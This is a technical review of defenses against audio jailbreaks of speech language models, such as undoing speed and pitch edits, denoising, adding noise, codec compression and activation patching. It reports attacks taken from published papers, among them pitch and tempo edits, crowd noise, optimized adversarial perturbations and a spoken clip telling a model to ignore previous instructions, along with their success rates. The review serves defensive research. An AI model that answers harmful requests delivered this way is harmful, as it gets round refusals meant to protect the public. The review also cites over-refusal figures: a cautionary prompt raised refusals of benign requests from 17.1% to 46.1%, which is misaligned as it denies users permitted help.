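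This works for a large, crude shift but can miss a smaller one. After a rise of 4 semitones, the man's voice has a pitch of 151 Hz and resonances that imply a vocal tract of 13.9 centimeters, which would be unremarkable for a woman with a low voice. An attacker can also use a pitch shifter that preserves the resonances. The edited clip then has a pitch of 190 Hz and the resonances of a grown man, so it resembles a man who is excited or calling across a room. Resonances also change with every vowel, so a short request gives only a rough estimate of tract length.

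Attackers don't need large shifts. Feng and colleagues shifted pitch by at most 2.8 semitones down or 3.2 up. The combined attack by Hughes and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 20 semitones either way, but they drew the settings from a bell curve centered on no change. About two thirds of the pitch settings fell within 5 semitones of the original, and about two thirds of the speed settings fell between 0.77 and 1.30 times normal, so most of these clips would pass for somebody's ordinary voice.

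If the normalizer misjudges the woman, it lowers her voice by 8 semitones. When Cheng and colleagues tested that edit as an attack, it made SALMONN-13B more likely to answer harmful requests. On a susceptible model, the correction could therefore weaken refusals for people who never edited their audio.

A designer can avoid guessing by moving every voice to the same pitch. With a target of 150 Hz, the man's plain recording rises by 3.9 semitones and the edited copy falls by 4.1, so both end up with the same pitch and resonances. This comes close to the formal aim of mapping every version of an utterance to one result. But nearly every user's speech then passes through a pitch shifter, and the model receives voices whose pitch and resonances don't quite match. The alternative is a gate that leaves ordinary-looking inputs alone, as Lindner and colleagues used for images. A gate that corrects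 only voices more than 6 semitones from 150 Hz leaves those between 106 and 212 Hz unchanged. This spares most adults needless processing, but it also leaves the man's edited copy, at 190 Hz, uncorrected.

### Edits that one correction cannot reverse

Shifting a whole clip by one amount changes the voice's average pitch but not how much the pitch varies. Cheng and colleagues' intonation edits divide a clip into equal segments and raise their pitch in steps, for example by 0, 4, 8 and 12 semitones. Lowering the whole clip by the average of 6 semitones leaves the first two segments 6 and 2 semitones too low and the last two 2 and 6 semitones too high. To undo the edit, the normalizer would have to find the segment boundaries and correct each segment separately.

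Expressive speech raises the same difficulty. In Qian and Li's clips, the variance of the fundamental frequency was 2.4 times as high in panicked speech as in neutral speech, and 1.8 times as high in angry speech. Shifting the average pitch would leave most of that variation in place. Pitch correction works even less well on whispers, because the vocal folds don't vibrate regularly and there is no stable fundamental frequency to measure. The whispered clips ran at 120 words a minute, so a rate corrector aiming for 150 would speed them up. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 28 of the 95 whispered requests, compared with 4 of the neutral ones.

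The order of edits also matters when an attack combines them. Hughes and colleagues changed speed first and pitch second, then mixed in background speech and noise, changed the volume and finally added music. An exact inverse would have to remove the music first and correct the speed last. A normalizer that starts with speed and pitch also stretches the background sounds, and it may base its estimates on the added speech instead of the original speaker's voice.

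### Resampling against optimized perturbations

Published tests of resampling as a defense mostly use a different kind of attack. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *ALMGuard*. They converted 520 harmful requests to speech and attacked four open models with AdvWave, which appends about 2.8 seconds of noise optimized against the model. The downsampling defense converts the audio from 16,000 samples a second to 14,000 and back. Of the other two audio baselines, one adds random noise and the other smooths the waveform by averaging neighboring samples. The figures are attack success rates in percent, as judged by a language model.

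| Model | No defense | Random noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 78.1 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 2.9 |
| Lyra-Base | 23.1 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

Jin and colleagues highlight ALMGuard's very large advantage on LLaMA-Omni, the model on which the simple defenses did worst. Downsampling removed 31% of the successful attacks on LLaMA-Omni and 88% of those on Qwen2-Audio. Adding random noise did better than ALMGuard on Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni.

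ALMGuard adds one fixed, precomputed signal to the spectrogram of every input, which pushes the model toward a stock refusal. Jin and colleagues optimized the signal on 50 requests under three kinds of attack. For three of the models, they confined it to 48 of the 128 frequency bands, choosing bands with a strong effect on refusal and a weak effect on speech recognition. ALMGuard isn't a normalizer, because it isn't designed to make differently edited versions of a request more alike, and the paper doesn't test it on speed or pitch edits.

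ALMGuard's advantage also shrinks when the attacker optimizes against it. In a test on LLaMA-Omni where the attacker had full knowledge of the defense, ALMGuard lowered attack success by only 11.9 points, to about 66%. Attack success was above 70% with all the other defenses.

Downsampling had little effect on speech comprehension. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on ordinary recorded speech rose from 6.9% to 7.9%, and Lyra-Base's barely changed. So poorer word recognition probably didn't cause the fall in attack success on Qwen2-Audio. The defense had no overall effect on persuasive requests read aloud by a synthesizer, which contain no added signal for resampling to disturb. Averaged over the four models, these requests succeeded 41.2% of the time without the defense and 42.6% with it.

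The attacks may depend on the high frequencies that downsampling removes. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio with AdvWave-P, a variant that spreads a quiet perturbation over the whole recording. They deleted one frequency band at a time from the perturbation and left the speech untouched. Deleting the top band of eight cut attack success from 76.7% to 5.4%. When they divided the frequencies more finely and deleted only the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz, attack success was 10%.

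But when Chen and colleagues divided the spectrum into bands of equal width or equal energy, removing any one band could sharply reduce the attack's success. They regard the result for the narrow top band as unresolved because they had no matched control for it. A simpler reading is that the attack needs the whole optimized signal and fails when almost any substantial part is removed. After Jin and colleagues' downsampling removed everything above 7,000 Hz, AdvWave-P still succeeded 34.8% of the time on the same model. They allowed a perturbation three times as large, which may explain why more of the attack survived. Some optimized attacks are also harder to break. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the attack still worked every time after the audio was rescaled by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2.

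Against ordinary edits, resampling of this kind does nothing, since a sped-up voice is still sped up afterwards.

### The missing test of speed and pitch correction

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that undoes speed or pitch edits and then measures refusals. The researchers who documented the problem tried other defenses. Cheng and colleagues put a spoken safety instruction before each clip, which lowered attack success on every model but left it high on several. Feng and colleagues tested a guard and a cautionary system prompt, and none of the defenses in their survey corrects speed or pitch.

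Qian and Li's Pro-Guard measures how unusual the delivery is and treats that as a warning sign, alongside checks on the words and on the model's response. In what they present as pilot results, the version that works through an ordinary API cut attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 46.3% to 6.3% and wrongly refused 2.8% of harmless emotional speech. Removing the check on the words did more harm than removing the check on delivery, so the combined result is weak evidence of what rate and pitch measurements can do alone.

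*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the processing itself. It applied resampling, speed changes and pitch shifts to speech carrying T-SemAttack, an optimized perturbation designed to make speech systems misrecognize words, not to obtain a harmful answer. The speed and pitch changes weren't reversing an earlier edit. The figures are word error rates, in percent, for the recognizer VibeVoice-ASR.

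| Processing | Speech with random noise | Speech with T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 103.9 |
| Resampling | 5.3 | 55.8 |
| Pitch shift | 3.7 | 70.6 |
| Speed change | 57.5 | 89.9 |

Resampling and pitch-shifting each disrupted part of the attack but left the transcript useless. On speech with only random noise, the speed change raised the word error rate from 3.9% to 57.5%, so most of the errors it produced on attacked speech may come from the processing and not from the attack. The pitch shift did no such damage. These results depend on the settings Zhang and colleagues chose, and a gentler speed change would presumably do less harm, but they show that a correction with the wrong factor could make speech much harder to understand.

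The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Cheng and colleagues' dataset records the exact edit behind every clip. An experimenter could slow the 1.5-times clips by the same factor, lower the raised voices by 8 semitones, and count explicit refusals. SALMONN-7B would be a good candidate, since the speed-up made it much more likely to answer. If refusals didn't return even with the correct factor, the damage from stretching the audio twice would be a likely cause. The experimenter could then repeat the test with the factor estimated from the audio, to measure how much estimation errors weaken the defense. As a control, the experimenter would also have to run unedited harmful and harmless speech through the same normalizer.

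Such a normalizer would also need to offer an advantage over simpler measures. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the cautionary system prompt cut the success rate of signal edits from 22.3% to 2.2%, lower than the rate for plain speech with no defense. It did this by making the models more reluctant in general, so their refusal rate on benign requests also rose, from 17.1% to 46.1%. Correcting speed and pitch would be worthwhile if it led the models to refuse a good part of the same attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

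## Removing background noise, or adding it

Correcting a clip's speed and pitch leaves any added noise in place. Removing noise is an older and better-studied problem, and researchers working on audio jailbreaks have mostly used existing tools for it. Some have also tried adding random noise to every recording to disrupt a signal that an attacker tuned precisely.

*Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) breaks noise reduction into three steps: transforming the sound into a form in which speech and noise separate, keeping the parts where speech dominates, and transforming the result back. Methods differ mainly in how they select those parts.

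### Spectral gating

Spectral gating decides with a threshold. Boussard, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings*, describe how Noisereduce, a popular tool of this kind, works. For a six-second request at 16,000 samples a second, the steps might look like this:

1. **Short-time spectrum.** The software cuts the waveform into overlapping 32-millisecond windows, one every 8 milliseconds, and computes the spectrum of each. This gives a grid with 257 frequency bands and 125 columns per second. Each cell $X(t,f)$ has a magnitude and a phase.
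2. **Noise estimate.** For each band $f$, the software calculates the mean level $\mu_f$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_f$, ideally from a stretch without speech.
3. **Threshold.** It sets the threshold at $\mu_f + z\sigma_f$. If the noise in a band averages −60 decibels with a standard deviation of 5, then $z = 1.5$ puts the threshold at −52.5 decibels.
4. **Mask.** Cells above the threshold get a 1 and the rest get a 0. The software usually smooths the mask so that neighboring cells don't switch on and off abruptly.
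5. **Reconstruction.** It multiplies the grid by the mask and converts the result back to a waveform. *High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023) describes a gate that reuses the noisy recording's phase at this step, because the mask changes only magnitudes.

Gating removes the noise between words and in empty frequency bands, but it leaves the noise that overlaps the speech, because a time-frequency cell that passes the gate keeps whatever noise it contains.

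Some noise also gets through on its own. For a steady random hiss measured in decibels, about 2% of noise cells exceed a threshold with $z = 1.5$. That is nearly 700 stray cells a second before smoothing, which a listener may hear as faint, random chirps called musical noise. Boussard and colleagues reduce this by averaging each cell with its neighbors before applying the threshold, so a sound has to span several cells to get through.

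Raising the threshold removes more of these cells, but also more speech. The weakest consonants, such as "f" and "th", can be nearly 30 decibels quieter than the loudest vowels, and they closely resemble hiss.

The noise estimate can do more damage if the software calculates it from the whole recording, including the speech, as Boussard and colleagues' algorithm does. Suppose the noise in one band sits near −60 decibels and the speech near −30, each with a standard deviation of 5. If speech occupies the band a tenth of the time, the threshold is about −42 decibels and the speech survives. If speech occupies it half the time, the mean rises to −45, the standard deviation to about 16 and the threshold to about −21, which is above nearly all the speech in that band. The problem is therefore worse for a short spoken request with few pauses than for birdsong with long gaps.

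Gating may not be worth doing when the noise is quiet. Boussard and colleagues tested several tools on a dataset of starling song mixed with outdoor noise, and scored how closely each tool's output matched the clean recording. When the song was 15 decibels louder than the noise, Noisereduce's output scored 11.65 decibels. The untreated mixture should score about 15, so the gate probably did more damage than the noise had. This is uncertain because the paper gives no untreated score and the comparison depends on how the dataset's makers measured loudness. When the song and noise were equally loud, the output scored 1.16, slightly better than the roughly 0 expected without treatment.

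### Neural enhancers

A neural enhancer can use the same grid but replace the threshold with a network that predicts the mask. Developers train it by mixing clean speech with recorded noise, so they know the right answer for every cell. A common target is

$$M(t,f) = \sqrt{\frac{|S(t,f)|^2}{|S(t,f)|^2+|N(t,f)|^2}}$$

where $S$ is the speech in the cell and $N$ the noise. If the two are equally strong, the cell keeps 71% of its magnitude. If the noise has ten times the amplitude of the speech, the cell keeps 10%. Other enhancers also correct the phase, or skip the grid and work directly on the waveform.

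A network can use context that a per-band threshold does not. For example, the harmonics of a vowel fall at multiples of the pitch, so the network can keep a weak harmonic at one of those frequencies. But the mask is still an estimate, and a value near zero deletes whatever was in the cell, including any speech. A whisper, a distant speaker or an unfamiliar accent may resemble the noise in the training data more than it resembles the speech there.

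An enhancer's performance also depends on the noise used to train it. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) compared ways of removing artificial Gaussian noise before speech recognition. A statistical filter from 1996 led to better transcripts than SEGAN, a neural enhancer, which they suspect did worse because its developers had trained it on real-world noise. An optimized perturbation is also unlike real-world noise, so an enhancer's good performance on street recordings is weak evidence that it will remove such a perturbation.

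### Adding noise to disrupt a tuned signal

Adding noise sounds like an odd way to protect a model that noise can confuse. The theory behind it, randomized smoothing, compares the plain recording $x$ with the attacked one $x+\delta$ after each has received fresh random noise. If the noise is much larger than $\delta$, the two sets of noisy recordings are statistically almost the same, so the model must respond to them in almost the same way on average. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each sample, the attack can change the probability of any particular response by at most

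$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This guarantee requires very loud noise for audio, because $\|\delta\|_2$ adds up the perturbation over the whole clip. A six-second clip has 96,000 samples, so $\|\delta\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{96{,}000} \approx 310$ times the perturbation's typical size in one sample. Even a weak guarantee, that the probability changes by at most 38 percentage points, requires $\sigma = \|\delta\|_2$, which makes the noise 50 decibels stronger than the perturbation. If the perturbation is 40 decibels quieter than the speech, the noise has to be 10 decibels louder than the speech.

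Practical defenses use much less noise and give up the guarantee. They rely on optimized perturbations being brittle. The attacker computed $\delta$ for one exact recording, so a small random change may stop it from working.

Even moderate noise can make speech hard to recognize. Olivier and Raj tested DeepSpeech2, an older speech recognizer, on clean recordings with Gaussian noise added as a defense. They also tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy. These are the word error rates at the stronger of their two noise levels:

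| Setup | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 9.7% |
| Added noise | 63% |
| Added noise, then the statistical filter | 33% |
| The same, with a vote over 16 noisy copies | 26% |
| Added noise, recognizer retrained on noisy speech, with the vote | 12% |

Retraining made the largest difference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) also treats a model's tolerance of Gaussian noise as the main requirement for this defense. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) does the same for models that identify speakers.

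Olivier and Raj had to vote word by word, because 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts. Voting on whether a voice model refuses would be easier, since there are only two outcomes. But with 16 copies, the model would have to process every request 16 times.

### Denoising and added noise in SPIRIT

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches against the same attack in *SPIRIT*. They used three synthetic voices to speak 246 harmful instructions. With full access to the model's internals, they then optimized a perturbation for each recording, for up to 1,000 steps, to make the model begin its answer agreeably. Neither Qwen2-Audio nor LLaMA-Omni gave a harmful answer to the unmodified recordings, by the paper's scoring. With the perturbations added, the attack succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% to LLaMA-Omni. Random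 noise had no such effect on either model.

The paper reports a defense success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. It gives defense figures only for Qwen2-Audio; for the defended LLaMA-Omni, it shows four sample answers. For the denoiser, Djanibekov and colleagues cite Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner's *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires* (2020). Sainburg also co-wrote the Noisereduce tool, so the denoiser was probably a version of it.

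The chat score in the table is a grade from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave to answers about speech, music and other sounds. The last two columns are word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with a clean test set and a harder one.

| Defense | Defense success | Chat score | Errors, clean speech | Errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
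| Denoising | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| White noise, 5/255 | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
| White noise, 15/255 | 98.6% | 5.47 | 15.56% | 40.64% |
| White noise, 25/255 | 95.9% | 5.25 | 27.88% | 58.10% |

Denoising cut attack success from 79.5% to 0.8%, which is about two successful requests per voice. It raised word error rates by a little under a third. It also lowered the chat score, which may be partly because some questions were about music or background sounds that a denoiser can remove.

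The weakest white noise protected the model almost as well but quadrupled the word error rate on harder speech. Stronger noise did much more damage without consistently improving protection. Djanibekov and colleagues took the noise defense from an earlier paper, *SpeechGuard*, and object to it mainly because of this damage.

The perturbation seems to have been very brittle. It could change any sample by up to 0.05, while the weakest noise setting, 5/255, is about 0.02. If both numbers use the same scale, noise well below the attack's limit was enough to break it. Brittleness would also explain why gating worked even though it leaves the perturbation in place under the loudest parts of the speech. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that deleting any one of several frequency bands could stop an attack on the same model.

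### Replacing activations instead of audio

Djanibekov and colleagues propose a different use for the denoiser. Their method, activation patching, keeps the original audio but replaces some of the model's internal activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce. It works in three steps:

1. Compare how each neuron responds to the attacked recording and to a clean version, and average the absolute difference over the clip.
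2. Select the neurons that differ most, for example the top 5%.
3. Process the attacked recording again, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the clean version.

In practice the defender has no clean version, so the method uses a denoised copy instead. It needs three times the inference of an undefended model, plus the denoising.

Patching 5% of neurons in the language model gave a defense success rate of 96.3% and a chat score of 6.80, marginally above the undefended score. Patching 20% raised the defense success rate to 99.1% and the chat score to 6.83, but transcription of clean speech was slightly less accurate than with plain denoising, with a word error rate of 3.66%.

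These defense rates come from an easier test than a deployed system would face. Djanibekov and colleagues measured protection by patching in activations from the original, unattacked recording, which no real defender has. This was a reasonable way to separate the effect of patching from the flaws of the denoiser, but if the method replaced every activation, the model would just be processing the clean request, which it already refused. They did use denoised audio to measure chat scores and word error rates. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, presents the high chat scores and the 99% protection together as the performance of a deployable defense. But Djanibekov and colleagues report no defense success rate for patching with denoised audio, so their paper doesn't show how well the deployable version works.

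### How much the 99.2% means

The figure for denoising alone doesn't have this problem, because the denoiser processed the attacked audio. That figure's weaknesses come from the scoring and the attack.

Djanibekov and colleagues scored answers by matching strings. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it contained a phrase such as "Sure" or "The steps are" and no phrase such as "I cannot". An irrelevant or garbled answer could therefore count as a successful defense. They acknowledge this, and the effect can be large. In one of their defenses, adding 1 to the activations of the most noise-sensitive 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder gave a defense success rate of 99.7% but raised the word error rate on clean speech to 86%, so the model was probably not recognizing harmful requests and refusing them. One of the four LLaMA-Omni answers that the paper lists as successfully defended consists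 only of repeated words about paying taxes.

String matching can also overstate the attack's success. One of the paper's examples of a jailbroken answer is a summary of *The Great Gatsby*, which Qwen2-Audio gave when asked for a book promoting illegal drugs. The attack also made some requests harder to recognize. In one attacked recording, the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed "bomb" as "van". If a model made the same error and explained how to build a van, string matching would count the answer as a jailbreak.

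Denoising probably restored many real refusals. Qwen2-Audio still transcribed denoised audiobooks well, and by the paper's scoring it gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. But the audiobooks were not attacked recordings, and a count of explicit refusals would be much better evidence than either result.

The attack also did not account for the denoiser, because Djanibekov and colleagues optimized each perturbation for an undefended Qwen2-Audio before the denoiser changed the input. They argue that a defense that stops an attacker with full access to the model will also stop weaker ones, but full access to the model does not include knowledge of the defense. An attacker who expected the denoiser could include it in the optimization, as Olivier and Raj did when they attacked their own defense. The 99.2% therefore applies to attackers who don't know that the system cleans its audio.

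### Perturbations that survived denoising

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, found denoising much less effective. They attacked SALMONN-7B by pairing a typed harmful prompt with a sound clip, which could be music or a boy asking about the world's highest mountain. They optimized the clip to make the model more likely to produce any of 66 hateful sentences, so one clip could work with many prompts. Another language model judged whether the answers were toxic.

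This design avoids one of the problems with SPIRIT. Because the harmful request is text, denoising can't lower attack success by making the request hard to hear.

Gupta and colleagues degraded nine of these clips in four ways. Before degradation, the attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time on average. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Treatment | Average change | Range across the nine clips |
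|---|---|---|
| Removing Gaussian noise | −9.4 | −28.3 to +5.0 |
| Keeping only a middle range of frequencies | +1.5 | −8.3 to +16.7 |
| Silencing short stretches | −7.2 | −25.0 to +5.0 |
| Playing the clip aloud and re-recording it on a phone | −17.2 | −43.3 to −6.7 |

The effect of denoising varied widely between clips, which the average doesn't show. Three clips lost more than 20 points each, while the other six changed by less than 7 points in either direction. The results appear to be based on 60 prompts per clip, so a 5-point change is only three answers.

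Denoising didn't help against the two clips that began with a "universal" snippet, a one-second burst of noise optimized to work in front of any recording. One attack was unchanged and the other became slightly more successful. A short, fairly loud burst may pass a noise gate just as speech does. Clips optimized for many prompts may also be harder to disrupt than SPIRIT's perturbations, each of which targeted a single recording and answer. But Gupta and colleagues don't name their denoising algorithm or its settings, and they used a different model from SPIRIT's, so the results could differ for several reasons.

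They also found that random noise, with no optimization, jailbroke SALMONN-7B on 8% of the prompts it otherwise refused.

### Crowd and machine noise

Both papers tested signals that an attacker had precisely tuned against the model. Crowd noise that a caller adds to a harmful request has no such tuning for a denoiser to disrupt, so denoising can help only by removing enough of the noise for the model to respond as it would to plain speech.

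Denoising may not help Qwen2-Audio, the model SPIRIT's 99.2% figure comes from, because crowd and white noise made it less likely to answer harmful requests in Cheng and colleagues' tests. It could help the two SALMONN models more, since crowd noise made them much more likely to answer. Neither SPIRIT nor Gupta and colleagues' paper measured whether removing such noise restores refusals.

Machine noise should be easier to remove than crowd noise. *Toward a Computational Neuroethology of Vocal Communication*, a review of methods for studying animal sounds, distinguishes stationary noise, such as the constant hum of electronics, from noise that comes and goes, such as a passing plane. A noise gate can measure a steady hum during one pause and use that level for the whole clip. Crowd noise varies in volume, and its voices occupy the same frequency bands as the request. A neural enhancer trained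 to keep speech may therefore keep some of the crowd too. If it keeps only the loudest voice, it may remove a quieter user's speech.

The noise in Cheng and colleagues' clips was also probably 30 decibels quieter than the speech. A noise gate would remove it from the pauses, where it is easy to detect, but leave it under the words. Whether that restores refusals depends on which part of the noise affects the model. An experimenter could find out by adding the noise only to the pauses in one set of clips and only under the words in another. As a control, clean speech would have to go through the same gate, because the gate might alter the speech more than such quiet noise did.

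Adding more noise to every request would probably be a mistake. It could make plain and noisy requests sound more alike, as a normalizer should, but all of them would then be noisy. White noise made SALMONN-13B much more likely to answer harmful requests, so a defense that added similar noise could weaken refusals even if the attacker hadn't edited the audio.

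## Rebuilding the audio with codecs, vocoders or a new voice

Re-synthesis goes further than removing noise from a recording. It reduces the recording to a simpler description, such as codec codes, a spectrogram or a transcript, and builds a new waveform from that description. Anything the description leaves out, possibly including an attacker's edit, can't reach the model.

The table orders the methods from those that usually discard the least to the one that discards the most. The entries are based on how each method works, and experiments have tested only a few of them.

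| Method | Speed | Pitch | Background noise | Emotion and accent | Quiet optimized perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, AAC or Opus | survives | survives | mostly survives | survive | often weaker |
| Neural codec | survives | survives | partly survives | survive | often gone at low bitrates |
| Spectrogram vocoder | survives | survives | mostly survives | survive | may be weaker |
| Diffusion purifier | survives | survives | weaker | mostly survive | often weaker |
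| Voice conversion | usually survives | moves to the new voice's range | weaker | partly survive | probably weaker |
| Transcribing and re-speaking | gone | gone | gone | gone | survives only through transcription errors |

Most of these methods aim to reproduce their input faithfully. A good codec gives $N(z) \approx z$ for any speech $z$, so if the input is an edited recording $e(x)$, the edit remains in the output. A normalizer should instead give nearly the same output for the edited recording as for the original, $N(e(x)) \approx N(x)$. A more faithful codec is therefore a worse normalizer, because it preserves edits such as a raised pitch or a faster tempo more accurately.

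### MP3, AAC and Opus

An MP3 encoder cuts a recording into short overlapping blocks and splits each block into frequencies. It estimates which components a listener won't hear because louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask them. It then stores audible components in fine steps and masked ones in coarse steps or not at all. AAC works in much the same way. Opus combines a similar method with a speech method that predicts each sample from earlier ones and stores the prediction errors.

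Coarse steps can erase a quiet perturbation. Suppose one component has a strength of 0.0320 and the attacker raises it by 1%, to 0.0323. If the encoder uses steps of 0.004, it stores both values as eight steps. A pitch shift survives because it moves the component to another frequency, where the encoder stores it as accurately as before.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, trace this defense to work by Andronic and colleagues, who found that MP3 compression removed the perturbations used to attack the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. They also point out that much voice traffic passes through a lossy codec anyway. Messaging apps store voice notes as Opus, and internet calls use Opus or a telephone format. Many voice products therefore already have some of this protection, though their codecs usually run at higher bitrates than a defender would choose.

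*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested MP3, AAC and added white noise against two kinds of attacker. (This is a different paper from Song and colleagues' *Audio Jailbreak*.) The stronger attacker controls the whole recording and can fit a perturbation to a particular harmful request. The weaker attacker plays a clip just after someone else finishes speaking to a voice assistant, without knowing in advance what that person will say.

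All three defenses reduced the stronger attacker's success, and added noise reduced it most. But the attack still worked on more than 20% of requests, where a request counts as a success if any of ten tries worked. With no defense, the basic version of this attack succeeded on 54% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. The weaker attacker's success rate stayed above 90% against every defense, both per try and per request.

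The weaker attacker did better, but the two attackers had different goals. The stronger attacker succeeded if a classifier judged the model's answer harmful. The weaker attacker succeeded if the model responded to an ordinary question with a fixed phrase, a rude statement that it couldn't give the answer. The 90% therefore measures how reliably an outsider could disrupt the assistant, and is little evidence of how often the model would refuse harmful requests. In tests on Qwen-Audio without a defense, Chen, Song and colleagues also used more dangerous phrases, including a claim that bleach cures COVID-19, and succeeded in at least 88% of tries.

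The weaker attacker's clip may also have survived compression because it contained audible speech, which codecs such as MP3 preserve. In the basic version, a voice tells the model to ignore previous instructions and respond with the phrase, and the perturbation only strengthens that command. Some of these clips worked without any perturbation, so the attack did not always depend on anything compression could remove. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the high rates, along with models' lack of safety training against commands added by an outsider.

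Loudness probably mattered too. In these attacks on single recordings, the perturbation could be as loud as the audio format allowed, and a codec that discards what people can't hear will keep a loud sound. The results are consistent with the finding that compression strips quiet perturbations, but they show that a defender can't count on the attacker keeping the perturbation quiet.

### Neural codecs

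A neural codec replaces the hand-designed rules of MP3 with networks trained to compress and rebuild sound. EnCodec, a widely used one, handles a six-second request at 24,000 samples a second roughly as follows:

1. **Encoder.** A network turns the 144,000 samples into 450 vectors, 75 for each second.
2. **Residual quantization.** For each vector, the codec finds the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of 1,024 vectors. It subtracts that entry, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and so on.
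3. **Storage.** The codec keeps only the entry numbers, at 10 bits each. With six codebooks this comes to 4,500 bits a second, about 3.4 kilobytes for the request.
4. **Decoder.** A second network adds up the chosen entries for each vector and turns the sums back into a waveform.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, write the second step as

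$$q_k = \arg\min_{e\in C_k}\|r_k-e\|_2,\qquad r_{k+1}=r_k-q_k,$$

where $r_1$ is the encoder's output, $C_k$ is the $k$-th codebook and $q_k$ is the chosen entry. The decoder receives $q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n$.

Suppose each vector is a single number. The first codebook contains −1, 0 and 1, the second −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the third −0.05, 0 and 0.05. A plain recording gives 0.81, and a perturbed copy gives 0.85. The first two codebooks represent both as $1-0.2=0.8$, which removes the perturbation. The third adds 0 to the plain value and 0.05 to the perturbed one, which restores the difference. Using more codebooks therefore reproduces the speech more accurately but also preserves more of the attack.

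An ordinary edit usually causes much larger changes. Raising a voice by 8 semitones changes the vectors throughout the clip, so the codec picks entries that describe a higher voice. Using very few codebooks might blur some of that detail, but it would also make the words less clear.

### Three cleaning steps against one attack

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues compared a neural codec with two simpler defenses in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. With full access to Qwen2-Audio, they optimized a four-second noise that made the model output "Hey Qwen". The noise was meant to let an attacker wake someone else's voice assistant without saying its name. They tested the original file and a copy played through a laptop speaker and recorded on a phone.

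| Processing | Setting | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Sample-rate change | 0.8 or 1.2 times | 100% | 0% |
| Sample-rate change | 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 times | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating | 25%, 50% or 75% noise reduction | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral gating | 100% noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

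EnCodec did best, and its one partial failure fits the account above. It uses 16 codebooks at 12 kilobits per second and 32 at 24, and the extra detail at the higher rate let the attack work again half the time.

The sample-rate test may be mislabeled. Raising the rate by a factor of 1.4 and then converting the audio back properly would have lost almost nothing, so the attack should have kept working, but it failed completely. Most likely, the model received the new samples as if they were still at 16,000 a second, which made the sound slower and lower. In that case, the test measured the effect of changing speed and pitch.

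The phone recording was more fragile, presumably because the speaker, the room and the microphone had already degraded the signal. It still survived all the partial noise reduction. Sadasivan and colleagues had prepared the attack for over-the-air use by shifting it in time, adding noise and blanking out random frequency bands while they optimized it. A noise gate also blanks out parts of the spectrum, so this preparation may have made the attack more resistant to gating.

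These percentages are rough because each is based on only ten outputs, so 70% means seven out of ten. The ten outputs were generated from a single optimized noise with different random seeds, so the percentages don't show how much the result would vary between noises.

The test also can't show whether a step restores refusals, because the clip contained no spoken request and "Hey Qwen" isn't a harmful answer. To apply the result to jailbreaks, an experimenter would need to put a harmful request through EnCodec at 12 kilobits a second and check that the model understood and refused it.

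### Protection that depends on the attack

Prescott and colleagues measured comprehension directly. They attacked small versions of two speech recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, with perturbations meant to cause as many transcription errors as possible. They then passed the attacked speech through several codecs. Here are the word error rates, in percent, for perturbations that could change each sample by at most 0.001:

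| Speech | Processing | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Attacked | None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| Attacked | MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Attacked | Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Attacked | EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Attacked | DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Attacked | Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 5.2 |

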